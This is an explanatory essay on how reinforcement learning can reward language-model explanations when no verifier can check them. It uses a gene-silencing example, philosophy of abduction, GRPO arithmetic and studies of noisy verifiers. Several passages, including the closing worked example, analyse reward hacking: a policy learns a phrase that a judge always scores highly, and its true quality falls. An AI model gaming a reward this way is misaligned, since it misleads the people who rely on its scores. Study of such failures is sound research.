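# Rewarding inference to the best explanation when no verifier can confirm the answer

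## What is inference to the best explanation, and why is it hard to reward?

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Doctors reason this way from symptoms to a disease, and biologists from a measurement to a mechanism. Language models now produce explanations too. Reinforcement learning, one of the main methods for improving these models, needs a score for every answer a model gives during training. A program can compute the score when the answer is a number or a piece of code, but such a program is seldom available for explanations, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

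Suppose that researchers silence the gene AARS in HepG2 cells, a line of liver-cancer cells, and the activity of another gene, ATAD2B, then changes. Cells need AARS to make protein because it encodes an enzyme that loads the amino acid alanine onto the small RNA molecules that carry it to a growing protein chain. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues use this pair of genes in a sample prompt in *rbio1*, asking only whether such a change is likely. The change is hypothetical here, and so are the following explanations for it. Cells that run short of loaded alanine carriers may switch on a general stress programme, which alters the activity of many genes, including ATAD2B. Or the loss of AARS may slow cell division, leaving fewer cells at whichever stage of division needs ATAD2B most. Or the silencing tool may have hit a neighbouring gene by accident, in which case the loss of AARS did not cause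 the change.

CRISPR interference lowers the activity of one chosen gene, a deliberate change called a *perturbation*. Sequencing the RNA of single cells then shows how the levels of other genes have changed. *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) turns five datasets of such experiments into PerturbQA, a benchmark whose questions mostly concern pairs of genes. A statistical test decides whether silencing gene p changed the level of gene g. If it did, g counts as *differentially expressed* and the pair is labeled 1; if not, the pair is labeled 0. Another label records whether the level rose or fell. Neither label includes a reason for the change, and databases rarely supply one. Only about 3% of the gene pairs in the test questions have a recorded physical interaction, and only about 20% share any database annotation.

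### Proposing hypotheses and choosing among them

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word *abduction* for reasoning that starts from a surprise. In a 1903 lecture manuscript (transcribed on FromThePage), he writes that an unexpected phenomenon upsets our habits of thinking, and that abduction is the reasoning by which we then arrive at a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces a schema he gave elsewhere, which can be paraphrased as follows: we notice a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be unsurprising; so we have reason to suspect that A is true. The conclusion is deliberately weak. We test A later, using deduction to work out what else it would imply and induction to compare those implications with new observations.

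In a passage that *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* quotes, Peirce requires a hypothesis from which one could have predicted the observed facts as certain, or at least as very probable. So someone who believed an explanation of the ATAD2B change beforehand should have expected the change; mentioning both genes in one sentence is not enough. This requirement is still easy to meet. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same fact. He also objected that the schema cannot be how anyone *finds* A, since A already appears in one of its premises.

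Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation" made the inference comparative. One concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any alternative would, so one must be in a position to reject the alternatives. Harman offered a short list of criteria for "better" (simpler, more plausible, explains more, less ad hoc). Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that Harman didn't specify how to weight these criteria and that two scientists might weight them differently. What "best" ought to mean is still in dispute. Harman, in *Competition for Evidential Support*, also observes that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and calls the question of when two hypotheses compete an unsolved problem for this form of inference. For example, the stress programme and the slower cell division could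 both be real, and evidence for one may or may not count against the other.

Many writers now use "abduction" and "inference to the best explanation" as synonyms, which blurs the difference between producing explanations and choosing among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, separates *hypothesis generation*, which produces the candidates, from *hypothesis selection*, which evaluates them and picks one. Some benchmarks require the model to choose the most plausible explanation from a list, while others require it to write its own. The survey notes that results in the field conflict. One review found abduction easier for language models than deduction or induction, the other two classical types of reasoning, while another found that models often struggle with it.

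Comparing candidate explanations can identify the true one only if it is among the candidates. Otherwise, the comparison selects what Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot", a problem discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). If the silencing tool hit a neighbouring gene and nobody thinks of that, even a careful comparison of the stress programme with the slower cell division will reach a false conclusion.

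### How a score becomes training

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it try, scoring the attempts, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (2026), which applies the method to gene perturbations, defines the language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the sequences of tokens (word fragments) it might give as an answer. Training needs a set of prompts, the policy, and a *verifier*, which is anything that assigns each answer a score, called the *reward*. The aim is to maximize the average reward.

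*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for cases where a program can check the answer exactly. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces it with a fixed function that gives a set reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. For mathematics, the function compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs a suite of tests, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes.

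The algorithm that most often goes with this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, reports that biological reasoning models have recently moved from supervised learning, in which a model imitates worked answers, towards reinforcement learning and GRPO in particular. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each answer an *advantage*:

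$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes that answer more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable. The algorithm keeps these changes small by clipping the effect of any single update and subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model.

Suppose the prompt asks whether silencing AARS in HepG2 cells changes ATAD2B, and the measured answer is yes. The policy gives four answers, each with a reason. The verifier can check only the yes or no.

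| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, through a general stress programme | 1 | +0.58 |
| Yes, because the cells divide more slowly | 1 | +0.58 |
| Yes, because the AARS enzyme sits on the ATAD2B gene and holds it in check (an invention) | 1 | +0.58 |
| No, the genes have nothing to do with each other | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) divides the sum of squares by G, which gives a standard deviation of √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each "yes" therefore gets 0.25/0.433 and the "no" gets −0.75/0.433.

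The invented mechanism receives the same reward as the other two. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that GRPO gives all correct answers to a prompt the same advantage, so training does not favor any particular distribution of probability among them. This may be tolerable in mathematics, because a wrong derivation usually leads to a wrong number. But a correct answer to a yes-or-no question about a gene will often come with a bad reason. *DC-W2S* (2026) raises this worry about biological models trained on outcomes alone, and adds that expert checking of the individual steps is costly or unavailable.

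If all four answers had been "yes", every advantage would have been zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with identical scores contributes nothing to the update, however many of its answers are wrong. A verifier that scores explanations must therefore give different scores to at least some of the explanations in a group for the model to learn from them.

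The advantage is also relative, because each explanation is scored against the others in its group. Suppose a verifier grades explanations from 0 to 1 and gives four poor ones 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The last gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values that one right answer and three wrong ones would get under an exact check. The four samples are what van Fraassen calls a bad lot, and the algorithm pushes the policy towards the best of them as strongly as it would towards the truth.

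The reward also affects hypothesis generation only through the hypotheses that the policy samples. *DeepSeekMath* compared its model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model's most common answer across many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right had not risen. The paper concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its fundamental capabilities. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in 2024, so it is thin evidence for a general law.

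### When the check is missing

*Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells* (2026) contrasts code, which a computer can execute and check against a known result, with biological reasoning, which relies on disconnected findings in the scientific literature and has no deterministic rules to run. *CellDuality* also says that unverifiable outcomes limit RLVR in biology. Since nothing can check an explanation's truth during training, researchers usually use a *proxy verifier*, which scores something that correlates with a good explanation. How much a proxy can do depends on why the explanation can't be checked, and the reasons vary considerably.

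Sometimes a decisive experiment exists but is too slow or too expensive. Training needs scores faster than any laboratory could produce them. The runs in *rbio1* lasted about ten days and 100,000 steps, with four answers to a prompt, or at least one answer every two or three seconds. Experiments that could test the explanation in the AARS case are even scarcer. To test whether the stress programme is responsible, a biologist would silence both AARS and the gene for the stress sensor, then check whether ATAD2B still changed, but few experiments on pairs of genes exist. Wu and colleagues restricted their benchmark to single genes partly for this reason, pointing to a dataset with fewer than 150 pairs. A proxy is most promising in cases like these because it stands in for a result that somebody could in principle obtain, and researchers can run a few of the real experiments to find out how often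 the proxy is wrong.

In other cases several hypotheses fit all the data. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. Newton's theory might have been false, or an unseen planet might have been pulling on Uranus. Astronomers couldn't tell which from the orbit alone, and the question stayed open until observers found Neptune. Similarly, the stress programme and the slower cell division both fit the data if all we know is that ATAD2B changed. A proxy built from that fact alone will score them equally. It can help if it also uses other information, such as recorded knowledge about the genes or a measurement for which the two hypotheses predict different results. Some rival theories make the same predictions everywhere, as Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's version of the ether theory do. No score for predictive success could separate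 them, so whoever builds the verifier has to supply another preference, such as one for the simpler theory.

The hardest cases are those where experts disagree about what would count as a correct answer. One biologist may accept "loss of AARS triggers a stress response" as fully explaining the ATAD2B change. Another may want the name of the protein that acts on the ATAD2B gene, and a third may regard the change as a side effect of sick cells that needs no explanation specific to ATAD2B. More experiments would not settle this, because the three could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the standard. A proxy that applies one written standard consistently is useful for training, but it cannot show that the standard is right.

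A policy trained on a proxy learns to raise the proxy's score. *DeepSeekMath* remarked that algorithms of this family rely fully on the reward signal, although even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps contained roughly 20% wrong labels. In *reward hacking*, the score rises while the thing it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong pressure to maximise it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that any non-trivial proxy can be exploited unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. In the AARS case, a policy might learn to attach a fluent stress-response story to every "yes", whichever genes the prompt names, because the verifier scores such stories highly.

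Researchers have tried five main kinds of proxy. A simulator, usually a model fitted to earlier experiments, predicts whether ATAD2B will change, and the reward depends on how closely the policy's answer agrees with that prediction. A knowledge-base reward scores an answer by whether it matches facts recorded in either the Gene Ontology (a curated database of what genes do and where in the cell they do it) or a knowledge graph (which stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity). Held-out prediction scores a hypothesis by how well it predicts data withheld from whoever wrote it. A likelihood reward is based on the probability that a language model assigns to some text, such as a known fact about AARS or a reference answer. A rubric grader is a second language model, the *judge*, which scores an explanation against a list of weighted criteria.

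## What makes one explanation better than another?

Each of the five proxies scores a quality that a good explanation should have, so the choice among them depends on what "best" means. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) distinguished two meanings. The *likeliest* explanation is the one that is most probably true. The *loveliest* is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing.

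In the AARS case, a similar explanation would be "ATAD2B changed because the cells reacted to the loss of AARS in some way that affects ATAD2B." A reward for likeliness alone would give that explanation nearly the maximum score, and the policy would learn to claim as little as possible. A reward for loveliness has the opposite fault because it favors detail. A policy could raise its score by naming a stress sensor, then the protein the sensor activates, then the stretch of DNA where that protein binds. Each addition would give more understanding if true, but would also be one more claim that could be false.

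Lipton thought that scientists use an explanation's loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would provide if true, as a guide to how likely it is. "Infer the likeliest explanation" is useless advice to someone who wants to know how to tell what is likely. Anyone who rewards a model for explanatory virtues also assumes that lovelier explanations are more likely to be true. Lipton himself asked why ours should be the loveliest of all possible worlds.

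The obvious defence of favouring lovely theories is their track record. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an overview of the debate, Cabrera doubts that the record is as good as it looks, because we remember the simple, unifying theories that succeeded and forget the ones that scientists abandoned. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both. We could do a small count of this kind with language models by taking questions with known answers and checking whether the lovelier explanation goes with the right answer.

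### Which virtues can a program compute?

Philosophers' lists of virtues differ, but fit with the evidence, simplicity, scope, mechanism and coherence with existing knowledge keep coming back in some form.

Fit is easy to compute when the hypothesis is an equation or a program, because one can run it and compare its output with the data. An explanation in English must first be converted into a prediction, and whatever converts it (usually another model) can make mistakes.

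A program can score simplicity by counting steps, assumptions or entities. But the count depends on the wording, and Lipton notes that the same explanation may look simple in one formulation and complex in another. For example, "a general stress programme" is only four words long but refers to a complex mechanism.

Scope, the range of observations a hypothesis accounts for, has a similar problem. A program can count those observations, but Norton (2021) points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that nobody has a neat rule for what counts as a separate observation. If a single regulator controls two hundred of the genes whose expression changed, a hypothesis that explains all those changes hasn't explained two hundred independent facts.

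A program can also detect whether an explanation names a mechanism and look up each step in a database, but it can't tell from this whether the steps took place in these cells. It can check coherence with existing knowledge in the same way, but this penalises real discoveries that conflict with that knowledge. For about twenty years, most physicists rejected Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in particles because it clashed with the wave theory.

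These virtues also conflict. Cabrera shows that coherence with background knowledge raises a hypothesis's probability. So does needing fewer extra assumptions, because A is always at least as probable as A and B together. But precision, scope and mechanism add content, which gives a hypothesis more ways to be false. The relation between truth and a reward that adds up points for all the virtues therefore depends on how each virtue is weighted.

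Lipton offers a sharper test than any of these. Many why-questions have the form "why this *rather than* that?", and a good answer cites a cause that made the difference. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women in one maternity ward of his hospital died of childbed fever far more often than women in the other. He ruled out any proposed cause that was the same in both wards. He settled on one that was present only in the ward with more deaths, where medical students went straight from autopsies to examining women.

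Similarly, one can ask why silencing AARS changed ATAD2B but not some other gene. "The cells were stressed" explains the difference only if the stress programme affects ATAD2B and not the other gene. Perturbation datasets record both the genes that changed and those that did not, so a verifier could score an explanation on how well it accounts for the difference. A generic stress explanation would score badly.

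Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to compute virtues and carried out something like the count that Cabrera found missing. Their method, IBE-Eval, works on everyday questions with two possible answers, such as whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. A language model writes an explanation for each answer as a chain of if–then steps, and software scores both chains on four features:

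- *Consistency*: GPT-3.5 translates the steps into the logic-programming language Prolog, and a solver tries to derive the conclusion from the premise.
- *Parsimony*: the program counts the rules in that derivation, and the nouns that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion.
- *Coherence*: a second model rates how strongly each "if" supports its "then".
- *Uncertainty*: a third model measures how much the explanation hedges.

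A linear regression, fitted on a small set of questions with known answers, supplies the weights. The higher-scoring explanation wins.

On one set of 500 questions, with explanations written by GPT-3.5, IBE-Eval picked the right answer 77% of the time. GPT-3.5 acting as a judge was right 59% of the time and human readers 95%, while guessing would give 50%. Averaged over three models and two question sets, IBE-Eval was right 73% of the time and the judge 54%. So the explanatory virtues carried some information about truth, at least for commonsense questions and models that are now old.

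Consistency did almost nothing to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Alone it scored between 51% and 55%, because the models could construct a valid derivation for either answer. In the paper's example, pricking the balloon lets air out, the pressure inside falls, and the outside air then makes the balloon expand. Each step follows formally from the previous one, but the outside air would make the balloon shrink.

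Hedging was the best single feature on that question set, at 70%. The models used more words like "might" when defending the wrong answer. Dalal and colleagues used this only to choose between finished explanations, and it is useful for that. It would probably fail quickly as a training reward, because a policy can delete "might" from a wrong explanation without changing anything else. It can trim the surplus nouns nearly as easily. A rubric grader can look for the same virtues by reading instead of counting, though it too needs a weight for each.

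### Priors, likelihoods and description length

Probability theory offers a principled way to set some of those weights. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E, known as the *posterior*. In logarithms it reads:

$$\log P(H \mid E) = \log P(E \mid H) + \log P(H) - \log P(E)$$

The *likelihood*, P(E | H), is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone saw the evidence. The last term is the same for every explanation of the same evidence, so it can't affect the ranking, and GRPO removes it anyway by subtracting the group's mean. That leaves a simple reward:

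$$R(H) = \log P(E \mid H) + \log P(H)$$

Let E be the measured size of the change in ATAD2B, and consider three explanations for it. AARS might regulate ATAD2B directly, or a general stress response might have caused the change. The third explanation is a chain of regulators invented by a policy, each tuned so that ATAD2B shifts by about the measured amount. The probabilities below are illustrative and err in favor of direct regulation.

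| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Bits for hypothesis | Bits for evidence | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 5.64 |
| General stress response | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 1.00 | 4.32 | 5.32 |
| Made-to-fit story | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 9.97 | 0.15 | 10.12 |

The made-to-fit story has by far the highest likelihood. If these three explanations were the answers in a GRPO group and the reward were the log-likelihood, the story would get an advantage of +1.38 and the other two would get negative advantages. If the reward also included the log-prior, the stress response would get +0.78, direct regulation +0.63 and the story −1.41.

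The columns in bits express the same reward as a message length. In an efficient code, a message of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. If you send someone the measurement by stating a hypothesis and then whatever the hypothesis leaves open, the total length is the negative of the reward (with logarithms to base 2), so the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest message. Compared with the stress response, the made-to-fit story takes about four fewer bits to state the measurement but nine more to state the hypothesis. Favoring the shortest message is a precise version of the preference for simplicity, and the number of words in an English explanation is a poor substitute for this length. The length depends on the code, however, and choosing the code amounts to choosing the prior.

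A small change in a prior can change the ranking. If direct regulation had a prior of 0.26 instead of 0.20, it would beat the stress response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream Bayesians accept any set of priors that obeys the probability axioms. That gives someone building a verifier little guidance on which priors to choose. Giving every rival the same prior still requires a choice, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Direct regulation gets 1/2 if the alternatives are "direct" and "indirect", and 1/3 if they are "direct", "stress" and "slower division".

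Lipton's later proposal was to let explanatory considerations such as simplicity and unification guide the priors. This answers an objection from Bas van Fraassen, who argued that a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule and then adds a bonus for good explanations will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If the virtues are already in the prior, no bonus is necessary. A reward that adds points for simplicity on top of log P(H) may well be counting simplicity twice. (Some philosophers defend the bonus all the same, because in certain simulations it brings the reasoner to a high probability for the true hypothesis faster.)

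Cabrera also describes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's more empirical idea, which treats priors as estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. For genes, one could count how often past experiments traced an effect like this one to a stress response and how often to direct regulation. This seems to me the most defensible source of priors where the records exist, but biologists' choices of what to study would bias the counts.

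Enough evidence can make the choice of prior less important. A second, independent measurement with the same likelihoods would put direct regulation ahead of the stress response, at 0.0020 to 0.00125. When a training prompt gives the policy only one measurement, the ranking depends mostly on the prior. A language model's own probabilities could supply either the prior or the likelihood, though using them has its own difficulties.

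### The best of a bad lot

The three priors in the table add up to 0.701. The remaining 0.299 belongs to explanations that nobody has written down. Suppose that these together give the evidence a probability of 0.10. Multiplying 0.299 by 0.10 gives 0.0299, which is higher than the product for any hypothesis in the table. The stress response still scores highest of the three listed hypotheses, but it has only about a one-in-three chance of being true.

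This is a numerical version of van Fraassen's bad lot objection. He argues that we have no reason to think the true explanation is usually among those we have considered. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén examines the best-known attempts to refute this argument and finds them all inadequate.

Lipton made two such attempts. The first was to compare a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. But "it was not a stress response" explains nothing about ATAD2B, so almost any positive story would beat it. The second was to argue that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were roughly true. They arrived at those background theories by the same process of proposing and ranking, so if they rank theories reliably, they must also propose them reliably.

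Dellsén answers that "reliable" can mean ranking theories correctly by the available evidence or ranking them by their closeness to the truth. The first is possible even when the background theories are badly wrong, but nobody can do the second directly. The geologists who first weighed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift ranked it below the theory of fixed continents, which their evidence favoured. A verifier built on today's biological literature could likewise rank explanations correctly by the evidence and still favour a false one.

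Jonah Schupbach objected that no form of inference can guarantee the quality of its inputs, and that even a valid deduction can reach a false conclusion if its premises are false. Dellsén replies, convincingly I think, that the premises of an inference to the best explanation can all be true while every candidate is false. Suppose you hear scratching in the wall and your cheese disappears, and you have thought only of a prank, a hallucination and cheese that has come to life. The prank may be the best of these explanations, but it is still very improbable because a mouse, which you haven't thought of, is much more likely.

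Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots* instead tightens the rule. You may believe a hypothesis only if you are justified in believing it is the best of all the *easily available* explanations, including those you would have found with reasonable care. This deals with what Davey calls easy bad lots, as when you blame one flatmate for a mess because anger kept you from thinking of the other.

In a hard bad lot, even careful experts know too little about the subject. Davey imagines searching a strange forest for Bigfoot without finding it. "There is no Bigfoot" currently scores best, but if you keep coming across surprises in the forest, you can't expect that ranking to last. Davey concludes that you aren't yet justified in calling it the best explanation. You need grounds to expect that it will still rank first as evidence comes in, as well as a high score now for simplicity, explanatory power and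 the like.

Davey's distinction also applies to sampling. If the policy has a 1% chance of writing the true explanation on each attempt, a group of four attempts contains it about 4% of the time and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. More sampling therefore helps with easy bad lots, but not when the policy never produces the true explanation.

GRPO computes each response's advantage relative to its group, so a poor group with rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 gets the same advantages (−1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41) as a good group with rewards 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9.

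That is not necessarily a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the inference that concludes only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals. Dellsén favors a similarly modest version, in which the best available explanation becomes a working hypothesis for further inquiry. One can read a GRPO update as similarly comparative, since it shifts the policy toward the better explanations in a group and away from the worse ones. If the reward tracks truth even at the low end of its scale, a policy can climb from 0.3 to 0.9 over many updates. But differences in reward among poor explanations may reflect style or chance, and the update is just as large when they do.

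Lipton's version of the rule requires the best explanation to be "sufficiently good". A verifier could apply this condition by giving zero to any answer that scores below 0.5. The poor group would then score four zeros and contribute no update, while the good group would be unaffected. But a policy whose answers all fall below the threshold would learn nothing. The threshold would also need a justification, and philosophers have no agreed account of "good enough" to base one on.

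Norton examined famous scientific cases for a special quality that makes good explanations credible, and did not find one. In his cases, the winning theory fitted the evidence, and its support came from the failings of its rivals. Either the evidence contradicted a rival, or the rival carried an *evidential debt*, meaning it needed further assumptions that had no evidence behind them. He reads the Semmelweis story the same way. Semmelweis looked for the one difference between the wards that mattered, and Norton thinks his reasoning can be understood without a notion of explanation.

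If Norton is right, a verifier might do better to score the evidence against the rival explanations than the appeal of the favoured one. For AARS, some of that evidence can be computed. If the silencing tool hit a neighbouring gene by accident, that gene's RNA should have fallen, and the sequencing data would show whether it did. If the cells were dividing more slowly, the mix of cells at different stages of division should have shifted. Each regulator invented for the made-to-fit story is another assumption that lacks evidence. Norton warns, though, that the step from "better than these rivals" to "best" is the fragile one, because it assumes that nobody has missed a serious rival. Scientists often leave that assumption unstated.

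### Scoring sets of hypotheses with GEAR

One response to bad lots is to reward the policy for producing a better lot. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores whole sets of hypotheses on three quantities, without using a reference answer. Its tasks are puzzles in which each observation pairs an input with an output, such as a list of numbers and a transformed version of that list, and each hypothesis is a short program.

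*Consistency* requires the program to reproduce every observation. *Generalizability* is the share of a fixed sample of inputs, S, on which the program gives a definite output. Suppose the observations are that 1, 10 and 100 all map to 1. A lookup table of those three facts is consistent but gives no output for any other input. "Reverse the digits" gives an output for every whole number, and "always answer 1" gives one for every input.

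*Diversity* measures how far the hypotheses disagree, in two ways. Write $P_f$ for the set of input–output pairs that hypothesis f predicts on S. Then γ is the average number of distinct predictions per input, and β averages the following distance over all pairs of hypotheses:

$$d(f_i, f_j) = 1 - \frac{|P_{f_i} \cap P_{f_j}|}{|P_{f_i} \cup P_{f_j}|}$$

Suppose one hypothesis predicts 1, 2, 3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and another predicts 1, 2, 2. Together they make four distinct predictions on three inputs, so γ = 4/3. They share two of the four, so β = 1/2.

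He and colleagues collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine language models, of which 17,835 were consistent with the observations. They report that grading against one reference answer would have rejected around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses. They also hid some observations and compared pairs of consistent hypotheses. In most settings, the hypothesis with the higher GEAR score was more likely to predict the hidden observations, though this advantage shrank as they hid more.

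They then trained three small models with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, not from group scores as GRPO does. They preferred an answer that ran as a program over one that didn't. If both ran, they preferred the consistent one, and if both were consistent, the one with the higher GEAR score.

With the better of two training schedules, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers in the required format rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of its hypotheses that were consistent rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. Its β rose from 0 to 0.20. On held-out problems, its first hypothesis was right 3.5% of the time, up from zero. Much of this improvement came from learning to write programs that run. Qwen-2.5-7B already did so 99% of the time and improved far less, with consistency rising from 3.7% to 4.1% and β from 0.03 to 0.07.

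GEAR can also give nearly maximum scores to programs that explain nothing, because it has no equivalent of a prior. Consider the program "answer 1 for 1, 10 and 100, and 7 for everything else", and a second program that answers 8 instead of 7. Both are consistent with the observations and cover every input. On a sample of 1,000 inputs that includes the three observed ones, γ is 1.997 out of 2 and β is 0.998 out of 1. A penalty for program length would help, as the description-length reward suggests, because each exception makes a program longer.

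Explanations of gene perturbations are written in ordinary language, not as programs. He and colleagues say that moving to ordinary language would require a dependable way to derive predictions from a text and to recognise when two texts mean the same thing. Then S could be a list of experiments. The stress-response and slower-division explanations both predict that silencing AARS changes ATAD2B, but they may make different predictions about silencing a gene that slows division without causing stress. If so, a diversity score would credit the pair for that difference, and a biologist would want to run that experiment next.

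## How wrong can a verifier be before training goes astray?

GEAR gives high scores to programs with arbitrary exceptions. That mistake is predictable, so a policy could learn to exploit it. Other mistakes follow no pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good, and *systematic* if it depends on something in the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword. Either kind can be a *false positive*, which rewards a bad answer, or a *false negative*, which denies a good answer its reward.

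### Random errors

Suppose a verifier gives each explanation 1 or 0. It accepts a bad explanation with probability a and rejects a good one with probability b. The expected rewards are then

$$E[r \mid \text{good}] = 1 - b, \qquad E[r \mid \text{bad}] = a,$$

and the gap between them is 1 − a − b. A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2 the gap is 0.5, so good explanations still earn more on average and training still favors them, only more weakly. At a + b = 1 the reward carries no information, and above 1 the policy learns to be wrong.

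GRPO's normalisation doesn't change the direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that good and bad answers differ in average advantage by (1 − a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the explanations are good, the error rates above reduce this difference from 2 to about 1.

Rad and colleagues assume that a and b are the same for every prompt and every answer, that the policy sometimes produces a good answer, and that each update is small. Under these assumptions, they predict that random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. This prediction no longer holds if training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The policy then settles where the reward signal balances the penalty, so a weaker signal leaves it less accurate however long it trains.

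Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs and randomly flipping some of the test results. The untrained model solved 12.8% of problems. After training, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, 13.4% with both at 0.5, and 0.16% with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up.

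False positives did more harm than false negatives. With a gap of 0.3, the model reached 14.6% when every error was a false positive and 16.0% when every error was a false negative. That is bad news for language-model judges. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, found that general-purpose models used as judges ran a higher risk of false positives than verifiers trained for the job. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite a language-model verifier for mathematics with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, a gap of about 0.50. (Rubric judges, too, mostly err by accepting.)

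Verifier errors within a GRPO group tend to occur together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, using 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. At that correlation, eight verdicts gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, although some of the correlation may only reflect differences in problem difficulty.

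Correlated errors can do little damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the rewards of whole groups with probability p. A flip reverses every advantage A in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, the same shrinkage as before with a = b = p. Qwen3 8B's average score on programming tests fell by less than 1 point at flip rates up to 20%, and by about 2 points at 30%, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Flipping the rewards of individual answers did more damage. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, against 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 for no flips. Individual flips scramble the ranking within a group, which is what GRPO learns from.

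### A trick that always scores

A systematic error can reward the same behavior every time, and the mathematics is much less forgiving. Write p(y) for the old probability of answer y, q(y) for the new one and r(y) for its reward. Training with a penalty of strength β maximizes

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

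$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. *GARDO* (2025) compares two answers by dividing one probability by the other, which removes Z:

$$\frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)} = \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\,e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

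A judge might give the full score of 1 to any explanation containing the phrase "a well-documented stress response", whichever genes the prompt names. If 2% of the policy's explanations use the phrase at first and all the others score 0.6, the odds of using it start at 0.02/0.98, and training multiplies them by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 55, which raises the share of explanations with the phrase to 53%. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is about 2,981, and the share rises to 98%.

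The quality figures in the table are based on the assumption that explanations using the trick have a true quality of 0.1 and that the others' score of 0.6 is accurate.

| Penalty β | Share using the trick | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

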